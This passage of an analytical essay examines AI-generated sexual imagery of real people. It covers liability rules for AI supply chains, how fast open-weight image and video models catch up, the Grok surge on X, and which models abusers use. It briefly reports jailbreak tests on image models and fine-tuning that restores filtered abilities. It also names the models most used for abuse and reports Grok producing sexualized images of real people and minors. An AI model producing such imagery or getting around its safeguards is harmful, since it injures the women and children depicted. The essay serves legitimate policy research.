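Without regulation, each firm adds safety until adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each firm stops at 0.25, and the product's safety level ends up at 0.50.

If the regulator then requires 0.40 from the app maker alone, the product becomes less safe, even though it already exceeded 0.40. The developer knows the app maker must reach 0.40 whatever happens, so the developer can add nothing and still collect its half. The app maker does all the work for a thin profit.

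| Rule | Developer adds | App maker adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| App maker must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, app maker 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires for every revenue split that gives both firms a share. A rule on the app maker set at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. Rules on both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer, as in the last row. The firms could not get the same result by promising each other, because once the developer had done its part, the app maker would earn more by stopping early.

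These findings are theoretical, and nobody has tested them on real firms, though simulations of 49,686 games, in which firms choose performance as well as safety, showed the same pattern. The model's assumptions also fit some suppliers much better than others. It assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, but a nudify app could not protect the women in the photographs and still provide its service. It assumes that the developer shares the app's revenue, but open-weight developers often earn nothing from the apps built on their models. It assumes that every firm obeys the rules or leaves the market, but an anonymous operator may do neither. The model also includes no rival developer to switch to, so displacement cannot occur in it.

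The model therefore fits a closed developer that sells access to a law-abiding photo app. If a court required modest safeguards from the app and none from its supplier, the supplier might cut its own safeguards. The model hardly applies to an offshore nudify service that runs a downloaded AI model.

### If most abusers switch anyway

Some of these arguments, including the claim about casual teenagers, work only if the displacement rate is low. Weil's case also depends on this if the goal is less abuse overall, because a firm that must pay for every abusive image its tools make will pay for precautions even if they only move the abuse to other tools.

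Other benefits of liability remain even when most refused users switch to another tool. Users who get a sexual image by accident would not try to make it elsewhere. Public posting matters even more. Suppose nine in ten refused users make the picture with another tool but keep it on their own computers, where it does 30% as much harm as one posted under the victim's own photograph. By the earlier formula, the leading firm's filter still avoids 73% of the harm. If the users post the new pictures just as widely, it avoids only 10%.

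Liability along the supply chain aims to lower the displacement rate itself. A refused user can switch only if another service is running, easy to find and able to take payment. Many of these services depend on large companies. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify websites, in which two big technology companies provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google's sign-in service worked on 53. Those companies are solvent and easy to find, though their responsibility for any one image is less direct than xAI's was for Grok's. Someone who runs an already downloaded model at home does not need any of these companies.

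## How fast image and video capabilities spread

Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can ignore a court order against a leading firm. How useful that model is depends on how quickly open-weight developers catch up with leading firms' products. Since 2022, open-weight image models have usually taken five to fourteen months to match the best closed model. In video, the most recent catch-up took about four months. People who wanted to abuse still images did not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, because they never needed the best model.

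### Still images in 2022

OpenAI demonstrated its first image generator, DALL-E, in early 2021 but kept it private. It did publish one component, CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a description. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes how hobbyists used CLIP to build their own generators, mostly for art. These generators required technical skill, and their pictures had flaws that made them recognizable as AI-generated.

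Three releases in 2022 changed this. In April OpenAI released DALL-E 2, the filtered closed model described earlier, whose pictures were nearly photorealistic. In August Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. DreamBooth, a method for teaching such a model what a particular person looks like from only three to five pictures, followed in September. The model hub Civitai opened in November, so within seven months of DALL-E 2's release, strangers could swap models of real people on a public website.

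Kamachee and colleagues write that the early misuse of Stable Diffusion largely involved celebrities. DreamBooth and similar methods made it possible to target anyone with a few photographs online. OpenAI's filters also blocked celebrity names. So from September 2022 an abuser could do more with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, than with DALL-E 2.

In general quality they were behind. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rates 165 image models by blind vote. Voters see two pictures made from the same description, without knowing which model made which, and pick the one they prefer. The votes produce an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the usual Elo formula holds, a model with a lead of D points wins this share of its comparisons:

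1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Voters should prefer a model 50% of the time when it has no lead over its rival, 64% when it leads by 100 points and 76% when it leads by 200. DALL-E 2 scores 542 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, scores 455, so voters should prefer DALL-E 2 about 62% of the time. The first open-weight model to match DALL-E 2 was Stable Diffusion 2.1 in December 2022, part of Stability AI's filtered second generation.

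### How long open-weight image models take to catch up

Later lags can be calculated from the same scores and release dates. The table shows seven closed models that had the highest score on the list when they came out, along with the first open-weight model to match or beat each one's score.

| Closed model | Released | Score | First open-weight model to match it | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
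| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | April 2022 | 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 8 |
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | September 2023 | 776 | Playground v2.5 | February 2024 | 5 |
| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 874 | Infinity 8B (ByteDance) | February 2025 | 14 |
| Imagen 3 v002 (Google) | December 2024 | 915 | HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | September 2025 | 9 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1010 | Ideogram 4.0 | June 2026 | 14 |
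| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | September 2025 | 1028 | Qwen-Image-2.1 (Alibaba) | September 2026 | 12 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 1100 | None by September 2026 | | More than 10 |

The six completed lags average about ten months, but small differences in score can change their length considerably. An open-weight model from the German company Black Forest Labs came within ten points of GPT Image 1 after seven months, and most people would not have noticed the remaining difference.

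The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, and that the gap had shortened. This estimate covers general-purpose AI as a whole. For still images it is roughly right but slightly too low, since three of the six lags in the table lasted a year or longer.

The gap in image quality between the best closed and best open models has also widened lately. In August 2024 it was only 49 points, and Black Forest Labs had made both models, selling one and giving the other away in the same month. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 scored 1195 and the best open-weight model scored 1035. With a lead of 160 points, voters prefer OpenAI's picture about 72% of the time.

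The exact size of such a gap is unreliable. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led an open-weight model from Nvidia by 109 points. In the later edition, the same two models were 178 points apart. Neither edition tests how convincingly a model can alter a photograph of a real person, which is the ability that matters most for NCII.

If good substitutes take ten months to arrive, the filter in the earlier invented example prevents about 458,000 images' worth of harm in that time. Even in the sceptics' bad case, the added harm then takes more than two years to cancel that gain. By then the firm will probably have replaced the model, and the process starts again with the new one.

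Suing leading AI firms only reduces abuse that needs the newest model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the lowest score of the 165 models on the list, yet Hawkins and colleagues found that people were still downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month in early 2025. Most of those downloads were probably for lawful uses. But the model is free, runs on modest computers and has years of add-ons, and a filter on GPT Image 2.5 doesn't change that.

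### Video

Video followed the same course a year or two later. Runway, a New York company, announced its Gen-2 video generator in March 2023, and Stability AI published Stable Video Diffusion in November. OpenAI showed Sora, which made longer and steadier clips, in February 2024, and Google showed Veo in May. OpenAI did not sell access to Sora until December. Among open-weight developers, the Israeli company Lightricks published LTX-Video in November 2024, Tencent published HunyuanVideo in December, and Alibaba published the first of its Wan 2.x models early in 2025. These releases came nine to twelve months after Sora's demonstration, but with almost no lag after it went on sale.

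These early open-weight models were not necessarily as good as the closed ones. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, a collection of blind-vote rankings from February 2026, scores Alibaba's Wan 2.2 at 1130 and the original Sora at 1071. Wan 2.2 came out in July 2025, seven months after Sora went on sale. Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 scores 1171, about the same as Google's Veo 2 at 1165, and came out eleven months after Veo 2. So in 2025, open-weight video models took about as long to match the quality of closed models as open-weight image models had.

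Then the closed models pulled away, partly because they could now generate sound along with the picture. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* covers models released up to May 2026. Its best open-weight model, a version of LTX from March, scored 976, against 1211 for the closed leaders from ByteDance and Alibaba. A gap that size means voters prefer the closed model about four times in five. The LTX model also scored 96 points below a version of Sora from September 2025.

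In July 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax released H3, a video model with downloadable weights, which roughly matched the leading image-to-video model about four months after that model came out. The best evidence on H3 comes from rankings of image-to-video models, which animate a picture supplied by the user. This is also the more worrying ability for NCII, because the picture can be a photograph of a real person. On Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with models up to August 2026, the best earlier open-weight model scored 955, H3 scored 1184 and the leader, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, released in March, scored 1191. The difference between H3 and Seedance 2.0 is within the margin of error. According to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*, H3 also took first place in video editing, which no open model had done before.

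The parity has limits. MiniMax held back the part of the system that produces higher-resolution video and the part that turns a user's request and reference pictures into a form the model handles well. People who run H3 themselves therefore get lower resolution and have to prepare the input on their own. The August score is probably for the full version on MiniMax's servers, so the downloadable version may be somewhat worse. On the day MiniMax released the weights, ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, a closed model that makes 30-second clips, twice H3's maximum length.

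Parity also depends on very few developers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, an autumn ranking that excludes closed models, puts H3 first with 1133 and Hyperflow H3 second with 1120. The next model, from Lightricks, scores 912. A companion ranking, *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, shows the same pattern for video made from text, with Pika H3 Flex in second place. The names suggest both runners-up are derivatives of H3. A preview from Sand.ai scored 1100 in August, so MiniMax was not quite alone, but without H3 the best open-weight video models would still be clearly behind.

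The companies with the leading closed models also differ between video and still images. The thirteen highest-rated image models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta, American firms that a victim in the United States can easily sue. In the August video ranking, ByteDance is first and Chinese companies hold four of the top six places. A judgment against OpenAI would therefore matter less for video, even if no open-weight model existed.

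### Whether developers will keep publishing their best models

Open-weight models stay close to the frontier only as long as a developer who can build a good one chooses to release its weights. Alibaba did this with its video models up to Wan 2.2. Artificial Analysis does not label Wan 2.6, Wan 2.7 or HappyHorse, Alibaba's strongest video model, as open-weight. In spring 2026, the blog RCTV noted that HappyHorse's website called the model fully open-sourced, although nobody could yet download the weights. In a May ranking by Arena (2026), which also collects blind votes, the top twelve text-to-video models were all proprietary, including two from Alibaba.

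For still images, Alibaba appears to sell a stronger model first and publish a weaker one later. It began selling Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, which scores 1088, in July 2026 and published Qwen-Image-2.1, which scores 1035, in September. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 is open-weight, but the preview of version 3.5 is not labeled open-weight. HiDream, a smaller developer, released an open-weight model in May 2026 and a better closed model in June.

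Other companies have instead opened their models or kept them open. Ideogram sold closed models for years and then published version 4.0. Lightricks has published every version of LTX on the lists, including the newest, from August 2026. MiniMax may have opened H3 because it had to win attention from better-known rivals, though a company with that motive can stop publishing its models once it has the attention.

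Much of the lag is therefore a business decision. Developers that can afford to build an equivalent of a closed model may decide to sell it instead of releasing it for free, which weakens the sceptics' common assumption that a free equivalent will always appear within months. But a decision to stop publishing only affects future models, and copies of H3 and Wan 2.2 are already on many people's computers.

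Legal risk already influences how MiniMax releases its models. Its licence for H3 excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, and companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need separate permission, according to *Seedance 2.5 już dostępne*, a post by the AI model host Atlas Cloud. In a statement on Hugging Face, MiniMax attributed the regional exclusions to unsettled regulation and the difficulty of compliance once others can change the weights, and offered licences to applicants from those regions who commit to guardrails. An established American company would probably respect such terms, but an anonymous app operator has no reason to, and Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms for open-weight models effectively unenforceable. MiniMax's legal concerns have therefore had less effect on who can get the model than on its licence.

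### How derivatives multiply

Hawkins and colleagues tried to count the derivatives that depict real people. They first collected every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", nearly all of which were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of a particular person. Then they searched Civitai and Hugging Face for derivatives of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, an open-weight family that Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024. They discarded models with few downloads and classified the remaining 15,349 by hand. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any pictures.

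"Deepfakes on Demand" found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly LoRA adapters and nearly all on Civitai. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022, an average of more than 400 times each. Of the 2,000 examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that the women had agreed. The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Uploads accelerated after the release of Flux, a better base model.

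Wagner and Cetinic studied Civitai as a whole, gathering records of 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models that users posted between November 2022 and December 2024. Only 9,948 of the models could produce pictures by themselves. The other 221,304 were adapters, about 22 for every standalone model. The total number of models grew by almost 9,000 a month. They estimate that about 15% of the adapters, or roughly 33,000, imitate particular people, which is close to the figure that Hawkins and colleagues reached separately.

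Both counts leave out private models, which may be more numerous. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's figure of 446,000 adapters trained with its service in 2024. That is twice as many as its users had published in two years, so at least half must have stayed off the public lists. An adapter made to abuse a classmate is more likely to be private than one of a film star, since few strangers would want it and publishing it could expose its maker.

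However, the counts exaggerate the number of separate ways to make NCII. Several models may depict the same celebrity, and a download doesn't show what the person did with the file. Some derivatives also keep part of the original model's safeguards. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face with three kinds of jailbreak, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. It counted only believable pictures that matched the harmful request, while the automatic detectors used in earlier tests also counted garbled pictures and pictures that no longer matched the request.

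By this stricter measure, many derivatives were still fairly safe, even without a separate filter. Others were high-risk, including some that had looked harmless before testing. But the sample came from Hugging Face, and most models of real people are on Civitai, where the results might be worse.

Thousands of people may have made the 35,000 models of real people, but most of the models were hosted on one website and derived from two model families. The growth in derivatives therefore doesn't mean that the number of independent suppliers also grew.

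### What "commoditized" can mean

Image generation is commoditized if many interchangeable suppliers offer it. Suppliers can be interchangeable in output quality, ease of use and reach. A lawsuit against a leading firm may still reduce abuse if the substitutes produce equally good images but are harder to use or reach fewer people.

The best open-weight models for still images have not yet matched the best proprietary ones. Besides the 160-point gap, the difference in price is a sign of this. OpenAI charges about $211 for a thousand pictures from GPT Image 2.5, while a good open-weight model from Black Forest Labs costs $12. OpenAI could not charge nearly eighteen times as much if customers thought the two were interchangeable. Slightly lower quality is widely available, with about 40 open-weight models from more than a dozen developers now scoring at least as high as DALL-E 3, OpenAI's best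 image model in 2023. An abuser needs a picture that other people will take for a real photograph, and derivatives of the 2022 models could already produce one.

Open-weight video models matched the leading closed ones only in the summer of 2026, mostly because of a single developer. Abuse rose before then. Kamachee and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, which discovered more than 260 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. A rise that steep must have started from a low base, and the figure does not separate closed tools from open ones. Still, its timing suggests that open video models, too, seem to become good enough for abuse well before they equal the closed ones.

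Ease of use is harder to measure. For still images, nudify apps have removed most of the difficulty. Kamachee and colleagues cite Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, which counted 34 providers of synthetic intimate images. Their websites together had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, just over a year after Stable Diffusion came out.

Open-weight video models are still much harder to use than closed ones. Atlas Cloud puts the smallest working version of H3 at 42.5 gigabytes. It can run on a consumer graphics card, but setting up a large model at home is slower and harder than typing a sentence into a phone. App makers will probably package such models into apps, as they did with image models. The still-image record suggests this could take about a year.

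The leading firms differ most from everyone else in their reach, which was the main reason for the damage Grok did in January 2026. ByteDance has since added its best video model to CapCut, its popular editing app, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* (2026) reports, and Google offers free video generation inside YouTube Shorts, according to RCTV. No open-weight model comes with an audience like that. The nudify apps had 24 million visitors, but most of them had probably gone looking for such a service.

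## Which tools the abuse is made with

Nobody knows what share of the sexual images that people make of others with AI comes from the leading firms' products, because researchers have counted only parts of the total. On X, a leading firm's chatbot posted millions of sexualized images in less than two weeks. On a forum where people trade explicit fakes, most of the pictures and videos that researchers could trace came from open-weight models.

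### The Grok surge

On December 29, 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering photographs with Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Elon Musk posted Grok pictures of himself in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Requests then rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) uses counts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from December 31 to January 8, about fourteen times as many.

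Those totals include harmless pictures. To estimate the sexualized share, the Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to pick out images containing women and the other to judge whether each image was sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used an AI tool to flag sexualized images in a random sample of 20,000. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, used a similar method on 20,000 images, mostly from the week before the surge.

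| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | 11 days from December 29 | December 25 to January 1 |
| People counted | Women | Anyone | Anyone |
| What counted | Images that an AI model judged sexual | Sexual poses or fluids, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing | Underwear, bikinis or similar clothing |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
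| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million | None |

The two totals differ mainly because the Times counted only women. Almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women, which is close to the Times' figure. The Center's count also covered two more days. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a third count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day in early January. That is on the same scale as the Times' estimate, which works out at about 8,300 an hour.

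The Center's estimate for children is less certain. Its sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, about 0.5%, which implies roughly 23,000 among the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud checked the images of young people by hand and found 30 girls and young women in minimal attire among 20,000 images, a much lower rate, but most of the images were from earlier days.

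None of these figures is a count of NCII. The Center did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs from pictures of invented people, or tell whether the person shown had agreed. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves, but Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies in which users called on Grok were to somebody else's post. That figure includes users who only wanted a question answered, so it is indirect evidence about the pictures. Only 6% of the images showed public figures the software recognized, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

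The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 accounts. The real average per account was higher, because a sample misses most of what a heavy user makes, but the abuse clearly did not depend on a few people. This is consistent with the argument that an editor built into a social network draws in many users who would never have looked for a separate tool.

Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about forty times as many sexualized images of women in nine days. But the forum's videos were more explicit, while many of Grok's pictures on X showed women in bikinis. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes much further than Grok.

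### What the January restrictions left open

On January 9, X limited image requests to paying subscribers (the Times gives the date as January 8). AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that subscribers' share of the images rose from 22% to virtually all of them. The number of images fell sharply, but anyone willing to pay could still make them. A few days later, X said it would stop everyone from using Grok's account to show real people in revealing clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from around half to below 10%. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

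These limits applied only to Grok's account on X. Since August 2025 xAI had offered a mode for adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's own website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations between users and Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it with people who appeared to be minors. The pictures outside X were far more explicit than those on X, though the sample cannot show how common such use was among all of Grok's users. Users could still make sexualized images of people with Grok on January 20.

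X had therefore removed the public audience but left the tool available, and outsiders could no longer measure the abuse. Researchers had been able to count Grok's public replies because X published them, but only xAI could count what users made in private on the website.

### Other closed products

Other leading firms may not have a problem comparable to the abuse of Grok. For its report *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience, a British nonprofit, collected 1,625 requests for altered images that users sent to Grok in a single hour on January 7. More than half contained the same or similar phrases, which served only to sexualize or degrade the person shown. Simple filters on requests could have caught many of them. According to the report, ChatGPT, which filters requests, and Google's Nano Banana, which prohibits explicit content, "have been far less visibly abused at scale".

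The analysts collected data only from X, where Grok posts its pictures publicly. ChatGPT shows its pictures only to the user who asked for them, so abuse there could be common without appearing in a count of public posts.

Other evidence nevertheless suggests that the difference is real. According to AI Forensics, Grok's users did not need tricks to get around any safeguard. In contrast, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of sexual fakes on the anonymous forum 4chan, found only a few posts about getting past the restrictions of general-purpose products. Kamachee and colleagues point out that xAI is also almost the only maker of a leading closed video model to have deliberately allowed sexual content.

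If the other leading firms' safeguards work about as well as they seem to, most of the abuse that suing a leading firm could still prevent is made with xAI's tools. Lawsuits against OpenAI or Google would then mainly give those firms a reason to keep their existing safeguards.

### Which open-weight video models people use

Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open-weight video models people use most for sexual content. They took ten families of general-purpose models, all with more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the preceding month, and searched for each family's name in six large Reddit communities. Three of the communities allow sexual content (NSFW, or "not safe for work") and three are for ordinary content (SFW).

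| Model family | Share of SFW search hits | Share of NSFW search hits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.79% | 40.08% | 2.54 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 23.95% | 45.51% | 1.90 |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 8.66% | 6.04% | 0.70 |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 10.88% | 0.45% | 0.04 |
| The other six combined | 40.73% | 7.93% | 0.19 |

The ratio divides a model's share of the NSFW hits by its share of the SFW hits. A model equally popular in both kinds of community would score 1. Wan's score of 2.54 means that its share of the sexual discussion was about two and a half times its share of the ordinary discussion. The ratio does not measure the amount of sexual content. Stable Video Diffusion had a larger share of the NSFW hits than Wan, but a lower ratio because it was also more popular in the SFW communities.

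The ratio is also uninformative for a model that dominates both sexual and other videos. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others, a ratio of 1.04. Even if every sexual video there had come from Wan, the ratio would have been only 1.10.

The searches are weak evidence about NCII. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers did not search for NCII and assumed that a model popular for NSFW content is also popular for NCII. But NSFW content includes videos of invented people and of consenting adults. A search hit shows only that a post contained a model's name, and short names such as "Wan" may turn up in unrelated posts.

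The ten families are all open-weight, so the main comparison cannot show whether people prefer open or closed models. Kamachee and colleagues ran one extra search for Grok's video generator, in November 2025. It accounted for 12.7% of the NSFW discussion and had a ratio of 0.58, against 1.39 for Wan in the same comparison. (These ratios were evidently calculated differently from those in the table, but Grok's is well below Wan's either way.) Yet the surge followed within weeks, so past discussion of a tool was a poor predictor of what would happen once a company offered a similar one to a huge audience.

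### What people post on forums

Cui and colleagues examined finished pictures and videos instead of discussions. They collected 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, from a 4chan board where people ask strangers for sexual fakes. Automated detectors identified 15,902 images as AI-made sexual content. The researchers counted all 8,203 videos because they checked a random sample of 200 by hand and over 98% were AI-made sexual content. They then used a commercial detector that ranks the models most likely to have produced a picture, and attributed each item to the top-ranked model. For each video, they tested five frames and took the majority result.

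By this method, the Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42% of the images and Flux for 15%. Alibaba's Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos and Tencent's Hunyuan for 7%. Alibaba had reported filtering inappropriate content out of Wan's training data, but users can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. Alibaba described its filter in only one sentence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was poor or users overcame a good one.

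The detector's guesses are a rough guide, since nobody knows how well it recognizes the thousands of derivatives in use. It also works badly on real photographs in which software has changed only the clothing, so Cui and colleagues left 2,363 such images, about 15% of the total, out of the comparison. Nudify apps typically make this kind of picture, and Grok's users asked for it, so the method misses the images most likely to come from apps or closed products. Because the collection began about two weeks after X had blocked most undressing requests, it cannot show how many of Grok's pictures reached the board during the surge.

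Most people on the board do not run a model themselves but post a photograph and ask a more skilled user to alter it. The study found 16,876 such requests and matched about 23% of them to a reply. The true share is probably higher, because the matching relied on recognizing faces. Sixty-one named accounts posted 21% of all the material. Someone whom a leading firm's chatbot refuses can therefore ask on the board, as well as use a nudify app or run a model at home, although most requests on the board appear to fail.

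About 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies, which often covered sites that concentrate on celebrities. SDXL, the third generation of Stable Diffusion, made 36% of the images of celebrities but 18% of the images of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the many adapters that depict particular celebrities. A video can be made from a single photograph, so the lack of a ready-made adapter gives ordinary people little protection there. Wan made 61% of the videos of celebrities and 71% of the rest.

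An earlier study, *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), found a closed model more prominent in forum discussions. It analysed 282,154 comments from a different 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all dating from June to November 2025, before the surge. On 4chan, Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%. Even among users with considerable technical skill, a leading firm's product was therefore already mentioned about as often as the best-known open-weight family.

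Mentions of Grok do not show that it was used for abuse, however, because a complaint that it had refused a request would count the same as a boast that it had complied. In the rest of the 4chan discussion, people favored tools they control themselves. About 75% of requests for resources were for adapters, models and other means of making images independently. Nearly 90% of reactions to shared adapters were positive, whereas 30% of reactions to links to nudify products were negative.

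On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one of 54 commercial nudify apps, and two-thirds contained a referral link. The modified model that 4chan users mentioned most came up 1,049 times there but 18 times on Reddit. Skilled users seem to run their own models while others buy a service, so the apparent share of each tool depends heavily on which forum researchers study.

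### Child sexual abuse material

The best evidence on AI-generated CSAM comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, which can legally view such material in the UK. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) records 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024, and 65% of the videos fell into the most severe legal category.

The total number of images and videos rose by 14%, much more slowly than the number of videos, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the foundation counted the same way in both years, the number of still images fell by about a third, to under 4,600. Some of the growth in video may therefore come from offenders who switched from pictures as the models improved. But the foundation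 counts only what its analysts find and assess, so changes in where they looked could also have affected the numbers.

The foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for these offenders because they run privately and nobody moderates them. It has seen offenders on the dark web warn one another against services that run on a company's servers, for fear that the company's records could identify them. Some forums ban members who use such services, such as Grok's video generator, to make abuse material. A lawsuit that makes a leading firm monitor its users more closely would have little effect on offenders who already avoid its services for fear of being identified.

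Less careful offenders do use companies' services. Medeiros and colleagues cite more than 30,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2025 about users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading images or typing requests. Most of these reports must have come from services whose operators could see the attempts. The figure does not separate leading firms from smaller ones.

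The foundation's count of 8,029 items for a whole year is not directly comparable with the Center's estimate that Grok made 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days. The foundation's analysts assess each item against the UK's legal definition of child sexual abuse imagery, while the Center's estimate includes images of children in swimwear.

Reports from victims do not show which tools were used either. The foundation and the charity Childline run a confidential helpline that children in the UK can use to have sexual images of themselves removed. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed somebody had faked the image, against 397 in all of 2025. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, and a child who finds one rarely knows how it was made.

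### What nudify apps run on

Nudify apps may produce more NCII than the forums do, but researchers know least about the models behind them. Medeiros and colleagues identified 54 apps but not the model behind any of them. The 4chan study could not include pictures that apps deliver privately to customers. Kamachee and colleagues describe derivatives of open-weight models as the source of nudify apps, but they did not measure how many apps use them.

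Timing and price both suggest that most apps use open-weight models. Nudify sites were already drawing millions of visitors in September 2023, two months before xAI launched Grok, and OpenAI's image models refused sexual requests at the time. Cui and colleagues cite apps that charge as little as six cents an image. At that price, an app would lose money reselling pictures from OpenAI's best image model, but could avoid a loss by running a good open-weight model. Some closed models are cheaper, however, so price alone does not rule out their use.

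Some apps may also use a leading firm's model. A lawsuit alleges that Grok powered a third-party app of this kind. An operator could also use both, sending some requests to a company's interface and others to a downloaded model, and customers would see no difference. Most of the abuse is probably made with open derivatives and some with leading firms' interfaces, but nobody has good figures for either share.

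A judgment against a leading firm can cut off only the apps that use its interface, so its effect depends on which models the apps run on. Researchers could try to identify those models by buying altered photographs of consenting adults from the apps, but the available detectors work worst on this kind of picture. A court can order a company to disclose which businesses bought access to its model, so litigation may reveal which models the apps use before research does.

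### Images made on home computers

The companies could provide the most nearly complete count, because their records can include requests for pictures that users never post. xAI could compare the abuse on X with the abuse on Grok's website. No company can count the pictures made with an open-weight model on someone else's computer. Researchers see them only if someone posts them where the researchers are looking, and the Internet Watch Foundation says that a substantial part of AI-generated CSAM stays out of its view on offline devices and encrypted networks.

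The hidden part of this abuse could easily be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people each made 18 sexual images of someone they knew over a year and showed them to nobody. That would be 1.8 million images, as many as the Times attributes to Grok over nine days, and no study described here would have detected any of them. Judging by downloads of the old Stable Diffusion models, 100,000 people would be a small fraction of those able to make such images. No evidence shows whether the real number is that high.

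## Whether misuse moves when one supplier is closed or restricted

Since 2022, a well-known deepfake site has shut down, the main hub for AI models of real people has banned such models, one developer has filtered its training images, and X has restricted Grok. After each change, abusers could stop, keep using tools they already had, or switch to another supplier.

Estimating the displacement rate takes three numbers: how much misuse stopped at the restricted supplier, how much misuse other suppliers had afterwards, and how much they would have had without the restriction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site with 1,000 abusive posts a week closes and a rival site goes from 500 posts a week to 900. If the rival would have grown to 600 anyway, 300 of the 1,000 posts moved, a displacement rate of 30%. Nobody has all three numbers for any case of NCII. Research on piracy and drug use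 comes closer, and helps explain why people switch in some cases but not others.

### The closure of a deepfake site

On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) a federal crime. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down, citing the loss of a critical service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treats the two events as a single shock and looks for its effects on three other online communities between November 2024 and September 2025. These were the 4chan board where people ask strangers for sexual fakes and two large general forums for explicit material, which the paper calls Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

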